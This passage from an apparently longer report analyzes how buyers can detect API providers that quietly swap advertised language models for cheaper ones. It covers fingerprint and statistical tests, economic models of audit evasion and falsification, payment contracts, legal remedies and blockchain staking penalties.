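Even so, resellers were probably trying to save money in fewer than 11 cases. In four of the failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, and a reseller has no obvious reason to make that substitution. In two others, endpoints advertised as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics contest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the real model on standard tasks. That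 is hard to believe here, since Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3% on the same contest. It seems more likely that the fingerprint matched the wrong model or that the resellers sent different requests to different models.

The fingerprint test also missed some of the worst service. Gemini-2.5-flash passed it at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. A reseller's prices did not predict how far its accuracy fell short.

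In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread among ten commercial gateways, which sell many developers' models through one API. They trained classifiers on the official APIs' answers to 55 questions, using features such as whether the answer was right and how many steps the model took. The classifier recognized 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5. Among the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, it recognized at least 89% of the answers from five, but less than half from three, and 13% from the worst.

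These figures describe a few services at one moment, and different settings could explain some of the unrecognized answers. Only quite unusual settings would bring the share down to 13%, though, and Lin and colleagues found no disclosure of such practices in the gateways' documents. One gateway also charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its own published prices and token counts implied.

### Checks by the model's developer

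A developer of open-weight models has reason to check the companies that host them, since users blame the model when a host runs it badly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publishes tools for this. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes one that sends a fixed set of prompts to a company hosting Kimi K2 and compares the results with those from Moonshot's API, looking at when the model calls a tool and what it sends to the tool.

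Most of the discrepancies these checks find seem to be accidental. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings caused many of the complaints about low benchmark scores. Moonshot then found widespread differences between its own API and those of other hosts, which it treats as engineering faults. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how easily such faults arise. On Moonshot's own API, K2 made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests, all in the correct format. When a developer first ran the same model on vLLM, a popular serving program, the results were very different.

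A failed check is therefore good evidence of poor service but weak evidence of fraud. The full set of checks is also slow, taking Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

### Audits that a provider can recognize

All of these results depend on the provider treating the auditor's requests like everyone else's. If the auditor uses a published set of prompts, the provider could recognize them and treat them differently. Zhang and colleagues note that some resellers now display badges for passing model verification. If a reseller could tell which requests were part of the check, its badge is very weak evidence of which model its customers get.

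The damage depends on how well the provider can tell audits from ordinary requests. Suppose that it uses the advertised model whenever it suspects an audit and the substitute otherwise. Let r be the share of audits that it suspects, and u the share of ordinary requests that it wrongly suspects. It now saves s on only a share 1 − u of requests, and pays the penalty F on only a share 1 − r of audits. With exact audits at a rate p, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

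p × F ≥ s × (1 − u)/(1 − r).

If the provider is only guessing which requests are audits, it suspects audits and ordinary requests at the same rate. The original condition then applies, and the required penalty in the running example is $20. If the provider suspects 90% of audits and 10% of ordinary requests, the required penalty rises to $180.

Zhu and colleagues designed the rank test with this in mind. It uses prompts from real conversations and sends each one only once, whereas the equality test repeats its prompts. But they did not try it against a provider that knew how the test worked.

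### Costly state falsification

Economists have a separate theory for cases where the informed party can tamper with the evidence. In *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, Lacker and Weinberg (1989) study two agents, one of whom is risk-averse and has a random income. Unlike in Townsend's model, both agents see a figure for that income for free, but the earner can pay to falsify it.

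Suppose it costs a borrower 30 cents to hide a dollar of income. If the borrower owes 50 cents of each extra dollar, hiding it gains 20 cents. If the borrower owes less than 30 cents, there is no reason to hide anything. A contract therefore prevents falsification only if the payment does not depend too strongly on observed income. For a broad class of costs, Lacker and Weinberg find that the best such contract keeps the payment constant over a range of low incomes, then raises it by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income. They also show that the best contract overall may allow some falsification, though never at the highest incomes.

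This reverses part of the lesson from Becker and Townsend, because a harsher penalty also makes falsifying the result more worthwhile.

*Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (Lauzier, 2021) models a situation closer to a provider's. An entrepreneur secretly chooses how hard to work and can then secretly manipulate the profit that the investor sees, much as a provider chooses a model and may then influence what the auditor sees. If the cost of manipulation is proportional to its size, the best contract gives the entrepreneur no reason to manipulate. If the cost rises more than proportionally, the best contract sometimes tolerates manipulation, because the strong rewards that encourage it also make the entrepreneur work harder. Lauzier also describes an earlier model by Keith Crocker and Joel Slemrod in which small lies cost little and only completely flat contracts, which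 give no incentive to work, prevent lying.

In the simplest version for hosted models, the provider can spend an amount K each month to make every audit come out clean. If it handles N requests a month, it can cheat on all of them and still pass for a profit of N × s − K. Honesty then requires two conditions,

p × F ≥ s and K ≥ N × s.

The second condition does not depend on the penalty. If a provider handles a million requests a month and saves $0.002 on each, getting clean audits has to cost it at least $2,000 a month. If it costs only $500, raising the penalty from $20 to $20,000 per detected request would have no effect. Large providers are harder to deter because their savings grow with traffic, while the cost of recognizing audits may not.

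The auditor therefore has to make falsification expensive, most directly by using requests that the provider cannot recognize as tests. The rank test and *API-TAIL* each need only one answer to an ordinary prompt, so an auditor could let a buyer use the API as usual and choose which answers to test after they arrive. By then, the provider can no longer send those requests to a better model. The provider could still give better service to customers who audit than to those who don't, so a clean result for one buyer would be weak evidence about the service that others receive.

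## Payments and penalties when the test makes errors

A statistical test of an API sometimes gives the wrong verdict on a batch of answers. Suppose a provider handles N requests a month and substitutes another model on a share q of them, saving s each time. The auditor tests a batch of answers in a random share p of months, and the provider pays a penalty F whenever the test flags the batch. The test has a false-alarm rate α and power π(q), which depends on the substitution rate.

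A provider that substitutes saves q × N × s a month and expects to pay p × F × π(q). An honest provider saves nothing and still expects to pay p × F × α. Honesty therefore pays at least as well as cheating when

p × F × (π(q) − α) ≥ q × N × s

for every substitution rate q. Only the gap between power and false-alarm rate deters cheating, because the provider pays for false alarms either way. With exact audits of single requests, q cancels out of the condition. Here it doesn't, because power is close to the false-alarm rate when q is small and then climbs steeply, so a penalty that deters one substitution rate may not deter another.

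The honest provider's expected loss, p × F × α, limits the penalty it will accept, since it will refuse any contract under which false alarms cost more than it earns. At the smallest penalty that deters a given rate q, this loss is

q × N × s × α/(π(q) − α).

The audit rate cancels out of this formula. Rare audits with large fines still save on testing, as Becker argued, but they cost an honest provider as much on average as frequent audits with small fines.

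*Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) is an early treatment of imperfect audits. In its model, a regulator sets a firm's prices using the costs the firm reports, and can later pay to see the actual cost. If the actual cost is lower than the report implied, the regulator orders a refund to consumers. A low cost can also be due to luck, so the audit does not prove that the firm lied.

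Ravikumar and Zhang (2011), in *Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance*, add errors to costly state verification. In their model, audits sometimes mislabel a low-income taxpayer as high-income, but never the reverse. The tax authority's best policy is to leave taxpayers alone until they have reported a low income for a set time, then audit them at random. Those who pass get a new audit-free period, while those the audit mislabels are punished and remain subject to random audits.

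### A million requests a month

Suppose a provider handles a million requests a month. It advertises Gemma-4-31B but saves $0.001 on each request it serves with the cheaper Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The auditor tests 200 short answers with *API-TAIL*, which counts the answers that are unusual for the advertised model. The highest false-alarm rate among the nine plainly honest Gemma endpoints was 0.3%.

| Substitution rate | Monthly saving | Power | Expected monthly penalty needed |
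|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | 29% | $174 |
| 10% | $100 | 89% | $113 |
| 25% | $250 | 100% | $251 |
| 100% | $1,000 | 100% (assumed) | $1,003 |

The last column is p × F. If the auditor tests every month, a penalty of about $1,000 per flag is enough for every row. If it tests one month in ten, the penalty has to be about $10,000. Testing more answers would not lower these penalties much. With 400 answers, power at a 5% rate rises to 51%, which lowers the first figure in the column to about $99 if the false-alarm rate stays the same. But a provider that always substitutes would still save $1,000.

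The example rests on several assumptions:

- The saving of $0.001 is illustrative, not an estimate for these two models.
- The provider substitutes at random and cannot tell which answers the auditor will test.
- The power figures come from simulated cheating, and the false-alarm rate from a few real endpoints.
- Power is 100% at full substitution. *API-TAIL* reports no figures above a 25% rate, and this assumption could be wrong. The test fits one temperature to the whole batch, which might hide part of the difference if every answer came from the substitute. In one Qwen experiment, the fitted temperature rose from 0.498 to 0.567 when only 10% of the answers were substituted.

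At substitution rates below 5%, the condition can fail by a wide margin. The test flags a Gemma batch only if at least nine short answers look strange, and at a 1% substitution rate a batch contains two substituted answers on average. Even if every substituted answer looked strange and no genuine answer did, the test would flag only about one batch in 4,700. The expected penalty would have to be about $47,000 a month to deter a saving of $10. With a $1,000 penalty, a provider can therefore profit by substituting a very small share of answers. It would gain less than $50 a month, which most buyers could probably tolerate.

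A substitute that the test almost never catches is a more serious problem. When Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform replaced Qwen3.8-27B and the answers were long, power was only 7% at a 25% substitution rate, against a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. The expected penalty would have to be about $3,700 a month to deter this. At a 10% rate, the reported power rounds to zero. If the true power is 0.5%, deterring a substitution that saves $100 takes a penalty of about $33,000 a month. If it is 0.2% or less, a cheating provider is no more likely to pay the penalty than an honest one, so no penalty deters cheating. As noted earlier, though, this particular substitution would probably save the provider very little.

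### What false alarms cost an honest provider

In the Gemma example, an honest provider expects to lose about $3 a month to false alarms. If it earns $0.0005 per request, as in the earlier examples, its monthly profit is $500, so the loss is tolerable.

Some honest providers would lose much more. With long answers, one plainly honest Gemma endpoint failed 6.9% of audits. At that false-alarm rate, the expected penalty needed rises to about $1,074, and the provider would lose $74 of it. Another endpoint, which stood out only because it advertised 4-bit weights, failed 13.5% of audits and would lose about $145. The Qwen host that openly adds its own system prompt fails at least 79% of audits. A similar penalty would cost it more than its whole profit, so it would have to refuse the contract or remove the prompt.

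Ravikumar and Zhang point out that an auditor can partly separate honest agents from cheats by auditing several times in quick succession, since an honest agent will eventually pass. Suppose the Gemma provider pays a penalty only if it fails two tests in a row. If the errors are independent, its expected loss falls from $3 to about one cent a month, while power at a 10% rate falls only from 89% to 79%. But errors caused by a host's settings recur, so the host with the system prompt would still fail both tests at least 62% of the time. The parties would have to agree on those settings beforehand.

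### Evidence that can be checked at any time

An auditor who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month has a 46% chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider at least once in a year. The risk of a false alarm also grows if a buyer checks the results after every answer and stops when they look bad. E-values measure evidence in a way that allows for repeated checking.

An e-value is a number calculated from data that is never negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, averages at most 1. It is easiest to understand as the result of a bet. Suppose the advertised model passes 61% of a buyer's tasks and a cheaper one passes 50%. A skeptic pays $1 for a ticket that returns $0.82 if the next answer passes and $1.28 if it fails. If the provider is honest, the ticket returns $1 on average, because

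0.61 × 0.82 + 0.39 × 1.28 ≈ 1.

If the provider always uses the cheaper model, the ticket returns $1.05 on average. A skeptic who starts with $1 and reinvests everything after each task has

M = 0.82^(passes) × 1.28^(failures).

M is also the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the results are under the cheaper model than under the advertised one. If the provider is honest, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of M ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An auditor who flags the provider when M reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the audit runs. If the provider always serves the cheaper model, M takes roughly 120 tasks to reach 20.

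Ordinary p-values do not have this property. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coin that lands heads seven times in eight tosses, with the only tail on the third toss. If the experimenter planned eight tosses, the p-value against a fair coin is 0.035, which is significant by the standards of many fields. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, the same data give 0.078. The e-value does not depend on the plan, and is about 8.5 in both cases when the alternative is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time.

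E-values also suit an auditor who has agreed on a set C of acceptable configurations. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) explain in *E-values as statistical evidence* that the skeptic can play a separate game against each possibility the null hypothesis allows and report the smallest fortune. That fortune grows large only if no configuration in C explains the answers well. A small e-value is not necessarily evidence of honesty, because the skeptic may have bet too cautiously.

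*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez) uses related mathematics to catch providers who overstate token counts. Its test caught them after fewer than about 70 outputs, with a false-alarm rate below 5%.

### Contracts that a buyer can leave

Velasevic and colleagues base a payment rule on this kind of evidence. In their model, the buyer scores each answer and can leave after any task, and the provider does not know what will make the buyer leave. The buyer wants a contract that makes the better model more profitable for the provider, whatever rule the buyer uses to decide when to leave.

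Two common-sense contracts fail. The first, which pays the provider for each success, fails if the buyer leaves after one success, because the provider then collects the same single payment whichever model it uses.

The second contract pays only if every task succeeds. For a fixed number of pass-or-fail tasks, this deters substitution at the lowest average payment. But if the buyer leaves only after the first failure, the record always contains a failure. The provider then never gets paid, so the best it can do is limit its losses by using the cheaper model.

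A time limit does not solve this. In one example, the good model costs c per task and passes 75% of the time, while the bad one is free and passes 25% of the time. The contract pays 2c if the buyer stays for one task and it passes, or 4c if the buyer stays for two and both pass. If the number of tasks is fixed in advance, cheating earns no more than honesty under either payment. But if the buyer leaves after a success on the first task and otherwise stays for a second, an honest provider earns c/4 on average, while a cheating one earns c/2.

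### Payment as a likelihood-ratio test

Velasevic and colleagues derive a contract that pays the provider a fixed amount B when the buyer leaves if M is at most 1, meaning that the provider's record is at least as probable under the advertised model as under the cheaper one. Otherwise it pays nothing. If the advertised model is Claude Opus 4.1, with a 61% success rate, and the cheaper one is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 50%, the provider is paid if it passes at least 55.5% of the tasks.

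For any one leaving rule, the smallest adequate B is

(extra cost of the better model)/(total variation distance).

The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of possible records. It is 0 if the two models give every set the same probability and 1 if no record could come from both. B must be at least this ratio for every leaving rule the contract allows.

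On the benchmark, Opus cost about 54 cents per task and Sonnet 16 cents. If the buyer always leaves after one task, the distance is 0.11 and B is about $3.45. If the buyer always stays for 25 tasks, Opus costs $9.49 more than Sonnet in total, the distance is about 0.42, and B is about $22.60. An honest provider would collect B only if it passed at least 14 of the 25 tasks, which it would do 77% of the time. It would receive about 69 cents per task on average, or 28% more than its costs.

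As with penalties, a payment that deters full substitution may not deter partial substitution. Under the 25-task contract, a provider that used Sonnet on a random quarter of tasks would gain about 21 cents overall. Raising the payment to about $26.90 would remove the gain at every substitution rate. Even then, a provider that could see its own score might use Opus until it had 14 passes and then switch to Sonnet.

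The contract minimizes the largest payment the buyer might owe rather than the average payment. A buyer who leaves after one successful task owes the same B as one who leaves after 25 tasks with 14 passes. In a small example, Velasevic and colleagues also computed the contract with the lowest average payment, which pays different amounts for different records. Both contracts ensure only that cheating is no more profitable than honesty, so an honest provider may still not cover its costs.

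The buyer can protect honest providers by paying whenever M is at most 1/α, for some α below 1. By Ville's inequality, an honest provider then goes unpaid with probability at most α, no matter when the buyer leaves. But the buyer may leave after one task, when M is at most 1.28 for Opus and Sonnet. If 1/α were 1.28 or more, the provider would always be paid for one task, and no finite payment could deter substitution. The buyer therefore has to set α above 0.78, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

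A minimum term would allow a smaller α, but the term would have to be much longer than 13 tasks to keep the payment reasonable. M exceeds 20 only after at least 13 failures. If the buyer always left after exactly 13 tasks, a contract with α = 0.05 would need a payment of about $42,000 to deter a saving of $5.

### When the models are unknown

Calculating M requires knowing how often each model succeeds. If the buyer does not know this, the provider can instead promise an average score s₀, with scores between 0 and 1. Before each score s arrives, the auditor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/(1 − s₀), and then multiplies its running total E, which starts at 1, by

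1 + λ(s₀ − s).

E rises after scores below the promised level and falls after scores above it. The provider gets paid if E is at most 1/α when the buyer leaves. If the provider's expected score is at least s₀ on every task, whatever happened on earlier tasks, it goes unpaid with probability at most α.

With s₀ = 0.61 and a stake of about 0.46, each pass multiplies E by 0.82 and each failure by 1.28, so E equals M for Opus and Sonnet. In Velasevic and colleagues' calculation with 25 tasks, stakes close to this one raised the required payment only slightly. The test works without the two models' costs and success rates, but the auditor needs to know them to set the payment.

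### Contracts computed from benchmark results

Velasevic and colleagues computed contracts from published results on 50 programming tasks, but did not try them on real providers. For Opus and Sonnet, they compared the required payment with what would be enough if the buyer's leaving date were known. The extra payment was larger when the contract could last longer, up to 200 tasks, and when it gave honest providers more protection.

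They also designed a contract to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable for the provider than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with both models at a high reasoning setting. It also deterred the provider from substituting any other Claude model on the leaderboard. This is encouraging because a buyer rarely knows which substitute a provider would choose, but the result does not hold in general. In an artificial example, a contract designed against one cheap model could fail to deter the use of another that was less accurate and more expensive to run.

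### Paying for quality instead of identity

If payment depends on quality, the auditor does not need a reference model, so the contract can cover models with closed weights. It also covers reduced reasoning effort, harmful system prompts and accidental faults, which a test of the model's identity might miss. The provider bears the cost of its own bugs, even those it did not know about, but it may also lose money if the buyer's tasks become harder. A buyer who needs a particular model, for instance to repeat an experiment, gets no protection against a substitute that scores equally well.

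Quality is also a much weaker signal of substitution. The Gemma test in *API-TAIL* used 200 answers to detect a 10% substitution rate with 89% power and a 0.3% false-alarm rate. To match those error rates using pass rates alone, an auditor would need about 300 tasks to distinguish Opus from Sonnet if Sonnet answered every request. If Sonnet answered only 10% of requests, the pass rate would fall from 61% to 59.9%, and the auditor would need about 31,000 tasks. The comparison is rough because the models are different.

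Scoring also costs money. Saig and colleagues studied contracts for fixing software bugs, using results from six OpenAI models. The buyer scored two fixes and could then pay to score eight more. When scoring was cheap, the buyer under the best contract paid for the second round only if both initial fixes passed. At a higher cost, the buyer paid for it only if both failed, and at a still higher cost, the buyer never paid for it.

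Buyers may be able to find a workable payment by trial and error. Sreenivas and Larson simulated their pay-for-results contract using data from open-weight models on two benchmarks. The buyer and the provider both adjusted their choices with bandit algorithms, which try different options and gradually favor those that have the highest payoffs. Both the buyer and the provider ended up close to the strategies the theory predicts.

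All of these contracts assume that both sides accept the scores. A buyer who grades the answers can save money by failing good ones. Automated tests that the parties agree on in advance would limit this, although a provider that knew the tests could tune a cheaper model to pass them.

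## Which penalties can be collected from a provider

In the Gemma example, with a million requests a month, the penalty per flag has to be about $1,000 if the auditor tests every month and about $10,000 if it tests one month in ten. If one buyer sends all of these requests at $0.003 each, it pays $3,000 a month, so the larger penalty is a little over three months' fees. That is modest by the standards of Becker's argument. Whether anyone could collect it depends on who can impose it and what they would have to prove.

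### Refunds and service credits

A provider can voluntarily refund a buyer on any evidence it finds convincing, including a statistical test, but buyers have few rights to demand a refund. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, fees are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise. Customers have 30 days from the date of an invoice to dispute it, so a buyer who tests only a few times a year could easily miss the deadline. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), users can reclaim unused credits within 24 hours of buying them, which does not help a buyer who has already spent them on answers from the wrong model.

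Cloud companies often compensate customers for downtime with "service credits". OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) uses the phrase more broadly, for any credit that a customer can spend on the company's services, including prepaid credit.

A refund deters cheating only if it covers much more than the tested answers. *API-TAIL* tests 200 answers, which cost the buyer 60 cents in this example. If each flag cost the provider the whole month's $3,000, testing slightly more than one month in three would be enough to deter cheating. The test does not measure the substitution rate, so the buyer and the provider would have to agree beforehand on the penalty for a flag.

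### What the terms of service allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover its API, provide the service "as is". Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to sign the agreement and that signing does not break its corporate rules. A buyer billed for one model and served another could still argue that Anthropic had overcharged them, since the terms set fees by reference to each model's published price. OpenAI's agreement gives a buyer more grounds for a claim, because OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. The warranty does not help customers who use beta services, because OpenAI accepts no liability for those.

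OpenRouter disclaims liability if a company hosting a model degrades or modifies it. A buyer who gets the wrong model through the marketplace would therefore probably have to make any claim against the host.

All three companies cap most of their liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, or $100 at OpenRouter if that is more. For the buyer in the example, the cap is $36,000 after a year. If every flag cost the provider that much, testing one month in 36 would be roughly enough, so the caps are not the main obstacle, at least for an established customer.

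A bigger obstacle is that contract law generally compensates buyers rather than punishing sellers. A buyer who received a cheaper model could usually claim the difference in value, and Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and the cost of finding a replacement. The parties can agree on a fixed sum in advance, but American courts generally refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the loss they could reasonably have expected. A $10,000 charge for one bad month of a $3,000 service might well fail this test. The buyer could explain that it tests only one month in ten, but that justifies the charge as a deterrent rather than as compensation. Rare audits with large fines are therefore hard to enforce through ordinary contracts.

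A provider that cheats all its customers saves money on all of them, but each customer can recover only its own loss. Customers of Anthropic and OpenRouter agree to arbitration and give up the right to join a class action. A buyer who spends $30 a month could recover at most $360 from Anthropic, which is probably less than the claim would cost to bring.

In an ordinary civil claim, the buyer has to show that substitution is more likely than not. Suppose that one provider in 100 substitutes on 10% of requests, and the rest are honest. With the Gemma test's 89% power and 0.3% false-alarm rate, a flagged provider is substituting with about 75% probability. If the false-alarm rate is 6.9%, as it was for one honest endpoint, the probability is only 12%. A flag could meet the civil standard, but only if the buyer can show that the test rarely flags honest providers that use the same settings.

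OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct, and deliberate substitution would presumably count as willful misconduct. But a test cannot distinguish deliberate substitution from a routing fault, so the buyer would need the provider's internal records to prove intent. If the weights are closed, the buyer also has no reference model to compare against. The buyer might also have to argue that its test was not reverse engineering, which both Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit.

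### Laws against misleading claims

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them. It does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone, so a statistical test is better evidence under this law than for a claim of willful misconduct. For a first offense, the FTC can usually order a company to stop, but can impose fines only if the company violates that order or a specific rule. These fines can exceed $50,000 per violation. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not recover customers' money through its most direct route to court.

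An honest host that loses sales to a cheating one can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising. Customers cannot sue under it. Rival hosts could be good auditors, since they already run the same open-weight models and know which settings produce odd results.

Customers can sue under state consumer-protection laws, and some have begun suing AI companies over similar complaints. In June 2026, subscribers filed a proposed class action alleging that Claude Max plans advertised as offering five and 20 times the usage of cheaper plans provide far less (Law360, *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*). In a case closer to substitution, two users allege that Perplexity sharply reduced its service partway through fixed-term subscriptions without telling them (Law360, *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*). Both cases concern subscriptions,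 and neither is about which model answered.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers. For widespread violations that several countries pursue together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries. Most API customers are businesses, though, and fall under a separate directive on misleading advertising, which lets each country set the penalties.

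Both directives let a court or regulator require a company to prove that a factual claim is accurate, and treat the claim as false if the company fails to do so. This could make a statistical test much more useful, because the test would only have to raise enough doubt for the court or regulator to ask the provider to prove which model it had run. The rule would also help buyers of closed models, because only the provider has the evidence.

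### Removal from a marketplace

OpenRouter reserves the right to add or remove models at any time. It does not need to convince a court, so it could act on a statistical test alone, perhaps after repeating the test to rule out one-off errors.

A host removed from the marketplace would lose most of its future profit if most of its customers came from there. A host with many direct customers would lose much less, and a small host might register again under another name. OpenRouter's reason to remove a cheating host is mainly commercial, since it disclaims liability for what hosts do. Its enterprise terms contain a similar disclaimer.

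### Stakes posted in advance

A provider can also deposit money, called a stake, before anyone accuses it of cheating. In some systems that sell AI answers through blockchains, a verifier reruns a random share of the provider's requests. If the results show that the provider cheated, a program takes part of the stake, a penalty called slashing. Shang and colleagues study systems built on EigenLayer, which lets people use cryptocurrency they have already pledged to secure the Ethereum blockchain as security for other services too.

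Nobody has to sue, because the program acts on the verifier's report. The result of a statistical test could serve as that report, but honest providers would then lose money to false alarms. At 5% annual interest, tying up a $10,000 stake also costs the provider about $42 a month, out of the $500 monthly profit in the Gemma example.

Let S be the stake, θ the fraction that the program takes after each detection, p the audit rate and s the saving from cheating. In a single round, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

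p × θ × S ≥ s.

This is the earlier deterrence condition with θ × S as the penalty. Shang and colleagues show that meeting it is not enough to deter a provider that keeps working under the same stake, because each penalty reduces the stake left for the next one.

Suppose cheating saves $1 per round, the verifier audits 1% of rounds and the program takes 20% of the remaining stake after each detection. A stake of $500 just satisfies the condition, since 0.01 × 0.2 × $500 = $1. After one detection, $400 is left and the expected penalty per round falls to 80 cents, while cheating still saves $1. After a second, $320 is left and the expected penalty falls to 64 cents.

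To find a large enough stake, Shang and colleagues compare the total savings of a provider that always cheats with its total penalties. They weight each round by a discount factor δ, which mainly reflects the chance that the provider is still in the system a round later. The savings add up to s/(1 − δ). After t rounds, the average remaining stake is S(1 − pθ)^t, so the expected penalties add up to pθS/(1 − δ(1 − pθ)). Honesty pays at least as well only if

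p × θ × S ≥ s × (1 + δpθ/(1 − δ)).

With p = 1%, θ = 20% and δ = 0.95, the multiplier in brackets is 1.038, so the stake has to be $519 instead of $500. The correction is small here, but it grows without limit as δ approaches 1, because a more patient provider cares more about the later rounds, when little of the stake is left. At δ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 1.2.

The correction may be larger in practice. Shang and colleagues treat a day as one round and put δ between 0.92 and 0.98, but their estimate that 0.5 to 1.5% of providers leave each day implies a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995 and a multiplier of about 1.13 to 1.4. The formula also allows at most one audit per round, while a provider may answer thousands of requests a day. If the verifier checked 1% of 1,000 daily requests, it would almost certainly catch a provider that cheated on every request, and would do so every day. If the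 program then took 20% of the stake once a day, the multiplier at δ = 0.95 would be 4.8.

Expelling providers whose stake falls below a minimum hardly helps, because the verifier would first have to catch them between 9 and 44 times. Taking the whole stake and expelling the provider at the first detection makes the original condition sufficient, because the provider also loses its future earnings. But one mistaken audit would then cost an honest provider its whole stake and those earnings. Rerunning a model on different hardware can give slightly different results, and Shang and colleagues think this is why real systems take only part of the stake.

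### How much cheating would pay in deployed systems

Shang and colleagues estimate how much a provider could gain by always cheating in three deployed systems. At δ = 0.95, the gain is 5.4 to 8.2% of honest earnings for EigenAI, 2.6 to 3.9% for VeriLLM and 1.5 to 2.5% for Sertn.

These figures look unreliable. For Sertn, the paper gives an audit rate of 0.5%, a slashed fraction of 10% and a saving of 15 to 25% of the fee. With these values, its own formula gives a gain of only 0.14 to 0.24%. The formula also assumes that the stake is exactly the one-round minimum. Shang and colleagues put actual stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward for a request. With EigenAI's audit rate and slashed fraction, their corrected condition requires only about 130 times the reward when cheating saves a quarter of it. If actual stakes are as large as they report, always cheating would lose money. The gap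 is a flaw in the one-round condition, but the paper does not show that providers in these systems can profit from it.

### Repairing the gap

The mechanism that Shang and colleagues propose has three parts.

- **Audits that respond to suspicion.** The system keeps a score based on signs such as unusual answers, changes in response times and disagreement with other providers. A higher score means more audits. With their suggested settings, the audit rate is 1% for a provider with no suspicious signs and would rise to about 23% for one that always cheated.
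- **Larger penalties for a bad record.** The program takes 20% of the stake from a provider with a clean reputation and up to 50% from one already caught cheating. If the first detection leaves $400, the next one takes $200 instead of $80.
- **Delayed withdrawal.** The program can still take part of the stake for 200 rounds after a provider asks for it back. This amount shrinks steadily over the period. A provider therefore can't cheat heavily and then leave at once with its money.

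Shang and colleagues prove that the mechanism deters providers that cheat at a constant rate, if they are patient enough and the rate is above a chosen minimum, such as 10%. However, the proof seems to assume that the stake is constant, which leaves out the effect that caused the problem. In simulations with a base penalty of 20%, the most profitable constant rate of cheating still raised a provider's earnings by about 2.9%. The gain disappeared at a base penalty of 30%.

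The analysis also assumes an honest verifier and exact audits. Shang and colleagues suggest handling dishonest verifiers with a panel that has at least one honest member. Inexact audits are a more basic problem for hosted models.

A simpler repair is to make the provider restore its stake after each penalty before it can serve anyone again. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) uses this rule. The amount at risk then never shrinks, so the one-round condition is enough. Qazi assumes that providers can always find the money immediately. A provider that couldn't would have to stop serving, which would punish it further.

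### Future profit as a stake

Qazi also counts the business that a caught provider loses. In this model, a provider that fails an audit loses its stake and then spends time on probation at lower pay. Let R be the resulting loss of future earnings and Γ the largest value, over all ways of cheating, of

(gain from cheating)/(increase in the chance of failing an audit).

If the program takes the whole stake, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

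S + δ × R ≥ Γ.

In the Gemma example with monthly tests, Γ is about $1,003 if the buyer is willing to ignore substitution rates below 5%. If a flagged provider loses a $600 stake and then spends a month on probation, at δ = 0.95 it has to earn about $424 less that month, which leaves $76 of its usual $500 profit. With a much smaller stake, the profit cut would have to be so large that the provider would do better to quit. Qazi considers AI inference especially hard to police because Γ grows without limit as substitutes become harder to recognize.

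Ordinary API providers post no stake, but they can still lose customers. Suppose that an honest provider earns v a month, cheating adds g, and all its customers leave for good once a test catches it. If the test makes no errors and the auditor runs it in a random share p of months, honesty pays at least as well when

p × δv/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

The fraction is the value of the future profit the provider would lose if caught. With v = $500, g = $1,000 and a monthly δ of 0.95, that value is $9,500, so testing in 11% of months is enough to deter cheating. If customers tend to leave soon anyway and δ is only 0.6, it falls to $750, and even monthly tests would not be enough. Price competition can also make the penalty too small. If it cut the provider's honest profit to $50 a month, the future profit of a host with very low prices might be worth only $950 even at δ = 0.95, which is less than g.

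All of this depends on customers finding out about the cheating. Suppose the provider has 100 equally large customers and cheats all of them, but only one runs a test. If that customer leaves quietly, the provider loses future profit worth $95 and still saves almost $1,000 a month by cheating the rest. Even with monthly tests, cheating stays profitable unless about 11% of its business leaves. The customer who runs the test therefore has to publish the result, and other customers have to believe it. They don't need legal proof, and with an open-weight model they can repeat the test themselves. But a false accusation can cost an honest provider just as much.

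Cheating can also stay hidden for a long time. Researchers used shadow APIs in 187 academic papers, and many of them probably never checked which model had answered. Even an exposed reseller might be able to start again under a new name. Qazi's model rules this out by assuming that a new identity costs at least as much as the provider would gain by escaping probation. That seems reasonable for a large company with a well-known brand, but not for an anonymous reseller.

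## Auditors who cannot commit to auditing

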